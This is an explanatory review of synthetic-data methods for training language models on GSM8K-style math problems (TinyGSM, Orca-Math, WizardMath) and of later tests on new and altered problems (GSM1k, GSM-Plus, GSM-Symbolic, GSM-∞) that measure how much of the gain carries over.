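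The student models came from Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models. Fine-tuning on TinyGSM raised the score of the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5 from 44.6% to 68.2%. A 125-million-parameter version reached 63.1%. Going from one third of the data to two thirds added about 10 points, but the last third added little.

Liu and colleagues also trained models of the same sizes on TinyGSM from scratch, without pretraining on general text. The 1.3B model reached 57.3% and the 125M model 53.1%, so a model trained on almost nothing but imitations of GSM8K can solve more than half of the benchmark. Narrow fitting is a serious possibility because these models had no other source of knowledge about the situations in the problems. Training on TinyGSM does not always produce such high scores, however. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (Carballo-Castro, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026)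 used it to train 161M-parameter models that fill in several missing words at a time. Running the same layers repeatedly raised their best GSM8K score from 13.7% to 24.0%.

Phi-1.5 scored 68.2%, still below its teacher, which scored 77.4% when writing code. Adding a verifier raised Phi-1.5's score to 81.5%, above the teacher's. For each test problem, Phi-1.5 wrote 48 programs, and the verifier, a second 1.3B model, chose one.

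The student wrote 48 programs for each of GSM8K's 7,473 real training problems, and a script labelled each program by whether its result matched the known answer. The verifier learned from these roughly 359,000 labelled attempts which of the student's programs tend to be right. The labels came from GSM8K's answers and not from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy did not limit the combined system. The 94% score with 32 attempts also suggests that a correct program was usually among the 48.

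The comparison with the teacher is uneven because GPT-3.5-Turbo had one attempt per problem and no verifier. It shows that extra attempts and real answers can make up for a weaker model, but not that the student reasons better than its teacher.

The verifier's size mattered more than the student's. A 125M student with a 1.3B verifier scored 76.1%, but a 1.3B student with a 125M verifier scored 71.7%. It is less clear what the verifier's scores depend on. In one published example it accepted a correct program, but its running scores for the individual parts made little sense. Liu and colleagues suspect that it relies on patterns in the model's output that may not hold elsewhere. Models in the same family seem to share these patterns, since a 350M verifier trained on the 350M student's attempts brought the 1.3B student to 78.1%, almost the same as the 78.3% from a 350M verifier trained on the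 1.3B student's own attempts.

The contamination check found 22 questions that shared 13 consecutive words with a test problem, and about 38,000 (0.35%) that shared eight. One of the 22 asks for the original price of a discounted book, as does the matching test problem, which is about a book that Kyle bought. The search would probably have missed this match if the teacher had written "price before the sale" instead of "original price", but Liu and colleagues knew of no better check.

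Liu and colleagues also tested the 1.3B student and verifier on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic word problems made by varying simpler ones in ways that often confuse language models. The models scored 75.6%. Liu and colleagues consider this a sign of robustness, but they give no SVAMP score from before the training, so it is unclear how much of the ability came from TinyGSM. The score is also about six points below the one on GSM8K, although SVAMP's underlying problems are generally easier.

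### Orca-Math

In *Orca-Math*, Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues (2024) aimed for a high score with far fewer problems, no code and one attempt per test question. They collected 36,217 seed problems from the training and validation portions of eleven datasets, including GSM8K. They then used agents, which are language models given particular roles, to create more problems.

The first agent, Ask Me Anything, turns a problem and its answer into a statement, then writes a question about each number in it. In an example from its prompt, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The new questions ask for April's sales, the ratio between the two months or the total. The agent produced 120,445 problems. They closely resemble MetaMath's backward questions, so a script could have checked the new solutions in the same way. Mitra and colleagues describe no such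 check, and the recorded answers were not entirely reliable. The Natalia example gives the ratio of April's sales to May's as "half", when it should be two.

Two more agents make problems harder. The Suggester proposes complications, and the Editor writes the harder problem. For example, a problem about a woman collecting coins from one fountain over four hours becomes one about four fountains over eight hours, each with its own rule for how the number of coins changes. 37,157 problems remained after two rounds and after removing those with solutions longer than 1,800 characters.

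The last 6,216 problems came from DMath, an existing dataset. Here the team did compare GPT-4-Turbo's answers with the known ones, and it dropped the 22% of the original 7,943 problems where the two didn't match. Some mismatches may have come from differences in format or mistakes in the dataset, but the rate suggests that the unchecked parts contain a fair number of wrong solutions. The four parts total just over 200,000 problems including the seeds, so the agents wrote about 158,000 of the "200K synthetic math problems" in the paper's abstract.

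Mitra and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B on GPT-4-Turbo's solutions with ordinary fine-tuning. The model scored 79.9% after one pass through the data, 81.5% after two and 80.4% after three, so the third pass didn't help. They then went back to the model from the first pass and trained it with preference learning, which uses both good and bad solutions.

1. The student writes four solutions to each training problem.
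2. GPT-4 compares each final answer with GPT-4-Turbo's answer and labels the solution right or wrong.
3. If all four are right, the team borrows wrong examples from other problems.
4. An algorithm called KTO, which needs only a right-or-wrong label for each solution, makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less so.

The score was 85.1% after the first round and 86.8% after the second, which is 5.3 points above the best score from fine-tuning alone. Using only the teacher's solutions as correct examples, without the student's own, lowered the first-round score by 2.3 points. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with the teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, so the procedure penalised the student for finding the right answer when the teacher was wrong.

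To check for contamination, the team compared the set of words in each GSM8K test question with those in its most similar training questions. Eight test questions had an overlap above the chosen threshold of 0.5. Seven of them already exceeded it with the seed problems alone, so the agents added only one more. This measure, too, can miss a paraphrase that uses different words.

Orca-Math also scored between 91% and 99% on six other sets of word problems: AddSub, ASDiv, MultiArith, SingleOp, SingleEq and SVAMP. Its seed problems included some from the training or validation portions of all six sets. The test questions were separate, but the model had practised on the same kinds of problem, so these scores provide little evidence about transfer to other kinds. There is also no comparison with Mistral 7B before this training.

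### Which efficiency claims hold up

The three methods economise on different things, as the main results show.

| Model | Parameters | Training problems | Teacher | Attempts per test problem | Solutions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath, 2023 (Llama 2) | 70B | 96,000 | ChatGPT and the team's own models | 1 | Prose | 81.6% |
| WizardMath, revised (Mistral) | 7B | 418,000 | GPT-4 | 1 | Prose | 90.7% |
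| WizardMath, revised (Llama 2) | 70B | 418,000 | GPT-4 | 1 | Prose | 92.8% |
| Phi-1.5 with TinyGSM | 1.3B | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1 | Python | 68.2% |
| The same with a verifier | 1.3B + 1.3B | 12.3 million, plus 7,473 real ones | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48 | Python | 81.5% |
| Orca-Math (Mistral) | 7B | 200,000 | GPT-4-Turbo | 1 | Prose | 86.8% |

TinyGSM's claim to need only a small model holds for memory but not for computation. Its full system has 2.6 billion parameters, and its 125M student scored 63.1% with one attempt per problem. But writing and scoring 48 programs takes about 18 times as much computation as writing one Orca-Math solution of the same length. The student also uses a Python interpreter for arithmetic.

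Mitra and colleagues emphasise that Orca-Math used orders of magnitude less data than other methods. TinyGSM did have about 60 times as many problems, but Orca-Math's student was five times as large and its teacher was much stronger. MetaMath and the revised WizardMath used only about twice as many examples as Orca-Math. The count of 200,000 problems also leaves out the preference rounds, in which GPT-4 judged about 1.6 million solutions written by the student, so Orca-Math still needed many calls to its teacher.

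Results from the same base model give some support to the claim about the data. Mistral 7B scored 81.5% after fine-tuning alone on Orca-Math's data, 77.9% with MetaMath's data and 82.8% with WizardMath's. Orca-Math's lead over MetaMath may come partly from scoring, because GPT-4 judged Orca-Math's answers and can recognise a correct number that a script would miss.

The revised *WizardMath* reports scores 3 to 6 points higher than MetaMath's with the same number of examples, but MetaMath used a weaker teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo. A better comparison is DART-Math, a dataset of about 590,000 examples whose solutions came from a specialised 7B model. It brought Mistral 7B to 82.6%, practically the same score as WizardMath's fine-tuning stage. WizardMath needed fewer examples, but DART-Math shows that a teacher much smaller than GPT-4 can be enough to reach that score.

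## Tests on new and altered problems: how much of the gain carries over

Independent researchers have tested models like these on new problems written in the style of GSM8K and on altered GSM8K problems. Models fine-tuned for mathematics kept 83% to 95% of their gain on the new problems, and MetaMath's models kept 68% to 79% on the altered ones.

### How Scale AI built GSM1k

GSM1k has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models. In a typical problem, a street performer breaks three guitar strings a week, each costing $3 to replace, and the question is how much he spends on strings in a year (3 × 3 × 52 = $468). Scale AI initially kept the problems private, so the models it tested in 2024 could not have learned them from the web.

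A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K is only informative if the two sets are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues showed each writer three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and asked for a new problem with the same number. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problems on which the two disagreed, a third of the total. After a further audit, the team removed more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

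Several checks suggest that the matching worked. Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. The second group was too small to detect a slight difference in difficulty, but its results make it unlikely that GSM1k is much harder. GSM1k may be slightly easier, because the strict answer check removed faulty problems of the kind that remain in GSM8K.

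### How much of the gain appears on GSM1k

The main GSM1k results do not include MetaMath, WizardMath, Orca-Math or the Phi model trained on TinyGSM. The most similar models tested are Xwin-Math, a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned for mathematics, and Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B whose developers used synthetic data to train a reward model that scores individual steps. Zhang and colleagues give few other details of how these models were trained, so the results apply to mathematical fine-tuning in general rather than to any one of the earlier datasets.

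Zhang and colleagues report how far each model's score drops from GSM8K to GSM1k. Subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's on each test shows how much of the gain from fine-tuning carries over, though the paper does not make this calculation. With the standard prompt, Xwin-Math 7B scored 55.2% on GSM8K and 49.2% on GSM1k, while its base model, Llama 2 7B, scored 14.1% and 11.6%. The gain was therefore 41.1 points on GSM8K and 37.6 on GSM1k, so about nine tenths carried over. The table repeats the calculation for the other models and for the alternative prompt, which uses eight simpler examples from outside GSM8K.

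| Model (base) | Standard prompt: gain on GSM8K | Gain on GSM1k | Share | Alternative prompt: gain on GSM8K | Gain on GSM1k | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xwin-Math 7B (Llama 2) | 41.1 | 37.6 | 91% | 38.8 | 36.9 | 95% |
| Xwin-Math 13B (Llama 2) | 42.4 | 35.0 | 83% | 38.1 | 34.4 | 90% |
| Xwin-Math 70B (Llama 2) | 25.4 | 22.8 | 90% | 23.6 | 21.8 | 92% |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 43.5 | 39.0 | 90% | 38.9 | 32.6 | 84% |

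The difference between two gains has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 7B model's shortfall of 3.5 points with the standard prompt could be due to chance, but the 13B model's shortfall of 7.4 points probably isn't. One point of the 13B model's shortfall comes from Llama 2 13B, which happened to do slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

The prompt also affects the plain drop from GSM8K to GSM1k. With the alternative prompt, the drop shrank from 6.0 to 3.3 points for Xwin-Math 7B, from 6.4 to 4.2 for the 13B model, from 3.4 to 0.5 for the 70B model, and from 6.3 to 3.4 for Phi-2. It stayed at about 5 points for Phi-1.5 and about 7 for Math-Shepherd. DeepSeekMath scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the standard prompt, under which the script often failed to match its answers, but 6 points lower with the alternative prompt. A drop of two or three points under a single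 prompt is therefore weak evidence about any one model, though Math-Shepherd's drop is large under both prompts.

### Why some models do worse on the new problems

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to memorisation. They found a modest rank correlation across models, 0.36, between the size of the drop and the probability that a model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, but there were clear exceptions. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Math-Shepherd's reward model passed on information about correct solutions even though the test problems never appeared in the training data.

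The GSM1k paper also suggests that the drops may come from training on data that resembles the benchmark and from choosing the model version that scores best on it. GSM1k cannot separate these causes, but choosing the best-scoring version could by itself explain much of Xwin-Math's drop under the alternative prompt, but not Math-Shepherd's.

This does not mean that the models had only memorised answers. Phi-2 still solved 50.4% of GSM1k, close to the 54.4% of Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues also found almost no drop in the scores of the strongest models, such as GPT-4o. They think these models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen those in GSM8K. They point out that only the largest of Mistral's models avoided such a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

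The high carry-over is good evidence against memorisation as the main source of the gains. But GSM1k deliberately copies GSM8K's style, so the carry-over does not rule out narrow fitting to that style.

### MetaMath on altered problems

Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Plus*, tested MetaMath itself. They made eight altered versions of each GSM8K test problem, or 10,552 in total. GPT-4 drafted the new problems, and people checked them and revised about 19%. One original problem says that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The eight alterations were:

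- **New numbers:** the ducks lay 20 eggs instead of 16, for example.
- **More digits:** 16 becomes 1,600.
- **Decimals or fractions:** an egg costs $2.50.
- **An added step:** Janet also uses two eggs for a hair mask.
- **Reversal:** Janet earns $18, and the question asks for the price of an egg.
- **Rewording:** the facts and the question stay the same.
- **An irrelevant detail:** Janet feeds two eggs to her parrot, but a neighbour replaces them.
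- **A missing fact:** the problem no longer says how many eggs the ducks lay, so the right response is that it cannot be solved.

The same subtraction shows how much of MetaMath's gain carries over to these problems.

| Base model | GSM8K, before and after MetaMath | GSM-Plus, before and after MetaMath | Share of gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.4% → 66.7% | 8.1% → 44.4% | 68% |
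| Llama 2 13B | 25.4% → 70.8% | 16.6% → 48.6% | 70% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.7% → 82.1% | 40.0% → 59.4% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% → 77.8% | 26.2% → 56.3% | 79% |

Without the unsolvable problems, the shares range from 72% to 84%. They are mostly lower than on GSM1k, but some of the alterations make a problem harder for any model, so the lower shares don't necessarily mean that MetaMath fits GSM8K more narrowly than Xwin-Math does. Each MetaMath model lost a smaller proportion of its GSM8K score than its base model did. With Llama 2 7B, for instance, the MetaMath model lost 34% and the base model 39%. With Mistral, the losses were 28% and 34%.

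In these tests, the 70B MetaMath model's lead over its teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, largely disappeared on altered problems. MetaMath beat GPT-3.5-Turbo by 8.5 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 1.8 on GSM-Plus. When the unsolvable problems are left out, MetaMath leads by 1.1 points.

Scores depended heavily on the type of alteration. New numbers and rewording made little difference to most models, which is further evidence against memorised answers. Adding a step lowered the scores of most models other than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 by more than 40%, and adding an irrelevant detail lowered the 13B MetaMath model's score by 39%. Li and colleagues also found that all models scored notably lower on reversed problems, even MetaMath, which had been trained on backward questions. Its good results on its developers' own backward test therefore probably depended partly on familiar templates.

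Three people with university degrees scored 97% on a sample of the original problems and 99% on the altered versions.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, then generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on these versions than on the originals. Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4% and Phi-3-mini from 85% to 80.7%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. The team suggested that test problems might have leaked into training data, and hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from that data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

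Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that many of the drops could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a statistical test that treats a model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, but 100 problems is a small sample. At a true accuracy of 85%, a score on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.6 points, so a drop like Phi-3-mini's is not unusual. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant if one accepts this argument.

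Some argue that a reasoner who understands a problem should solve it every time, even if the names in it change. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, sometimes failed renamed versions of problems after solving the originals. These failures show that the model is inconsistent, but not that it cannot reason, since an unreliable reasoner would behave the same way. They also don't show whether average scores fall, which is what matters for contamination.

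The arithmetic may also explain part of the drop, because the altered problems have more three-digit answers than the originals. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its written calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered set. With four calculations per solution, that difference would lower the score by about two points, out of a total drop of eight. Li and colleagues found little effect from changing the numbers across all 1,319 test problems. Some entries in the GSM-Symbolic results also look wrong. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B both score 74.6% on the altered problems, although their GSM8K scores are 20 points apart.

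Mirzadeh and colleagues tested Mathstral, a 7B Mistral model specialised in mathematics, but not MetaMath or WizardMath. Comparing Mathstral with the original Mistral 7B shows where that specialisation helps.

| Problems | Mistral 7B | Mathstral 7B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original GSM8K problems | 48.0% | 80.0% | 32.0 |
| New names and numbers | 41.1% | 74.0% | 32.9 |
| One more condition | 17.4% | 57.4% | 40.0 |
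| Two more conditions | 5.5% | 35.5% | 30.0 |
| An irrelevant statement | 16.2% | 20.4% | 4.2 |

Mathstral kept its advantage when problems had new numbers or extra conditions, but lost almost all of it when the problem contained an irrelevant statement. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. General models had the same weakness, and GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%. Giving Llama 3 8B eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant statement, did not restore its score.

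A likely explanation is that almost every number in an ordinary word problem is needed, so more practice on such problems strengthens the habit of using them all. TinyGSM includes some problems with irrelevant details for this reason. But the test may exaggerate the weakness, because some of its statements are not clearly irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A reader could reasonably leave out the donated items.

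### Longer problems

The extra conditions in the table come from a test of problem length. In one problem, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, for a total of $31. The next version lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24, and the last adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 63.4% with the first added condition and 37.5% with both, while GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 93.9% and 88.0%.

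Mirzadeh and colleagues take the accelerating fall in most models' accuracy as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But some decline is normal in any solver that occasionally makes mistakes, because a longer solution has more steps where it can make one. The team acknowledges that the new conditions can also add more than one step. The conditions also introduce ideas that the original problem lacked, such as a threshold.

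*Synthesis by Design* finds a similar decline with a different method. The researchers had a model translate each solution into a program, added a calculation to the program, and had the model write a problem to match. They repeated this up to eight times. All the models they tested became less accurate as the number of steps grew, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, which tended to overlook key information and make simple calculation errors in long solutions. Longer problems are therefore also harder for models that were not fine-tuned on imitations of GSM8K.

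Training on somewhat longer problems did not necessarily help with still longer ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one added condition. The model then scored slightly higher on other problems of that kind but lower on problems with two added conditions. They infer that more training data will not improve reasoning, but one model and 50 templates are limited evidence for that conclusion.

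### Supervised and reinforcement training

Later results suggest the training method matters too. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on 10,000 problems from GSM-∞, a program that generates GSM8K-style stories with 2 to 20 calculations. The program computes the answers itself, which avoids errors from a teacher model. They compared supervised fine-tuning on the program's written solutions with reinforcement learning by GRPO, which used only the final answers. GRPO improved the models' accuracy even on problems longer than any in the training set.

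The team then tested the models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| Model | Training | New GSM-∞ problems | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 2.4% | 0.357 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Supervised | 77.4% | 0.400 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Reinforcement | 64.5% | 0.479 |
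| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 13.5% | 0.594 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Supervised | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Reinforcement | 85.3% | 0.666 |

The smaller model scored higher on arithmetic after supervised training but higher on HotpotQA after reinforcement learning, so a large gain on the training task was a poor guide to transfer. Kabra and colleagues state that supervised training brought no improvement on HotpotQA, but the smaller model's score rose by 0.043. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the rise could be a small real gain or chance.

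Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from learning the required answer format. To check this, the team rewarded models only for putting their answer between the required markers. This raised the 0.6B model's HotpotQA score by about 0.02, compared with 0.12 from training on arithmetic problems. For the 1.7B model, the format reward alone added about 0.05, compared with 0.07 from arithmetic. The evidence that arithmetic practice improved reasoning about text is therefore good for the 0.6B model but weak for the 1.7B model.

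The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the solutions. The supervised models were trained on solutions from rigid templates, while the others were trained on solutions they had generated themselves. Training on an unfamiliar style may have weakened abilities that were useful for reading Wikipedia paragraphs. Supervised training on the models' own correct solutions, as in STaR, would show how much each change contributes to the difference.
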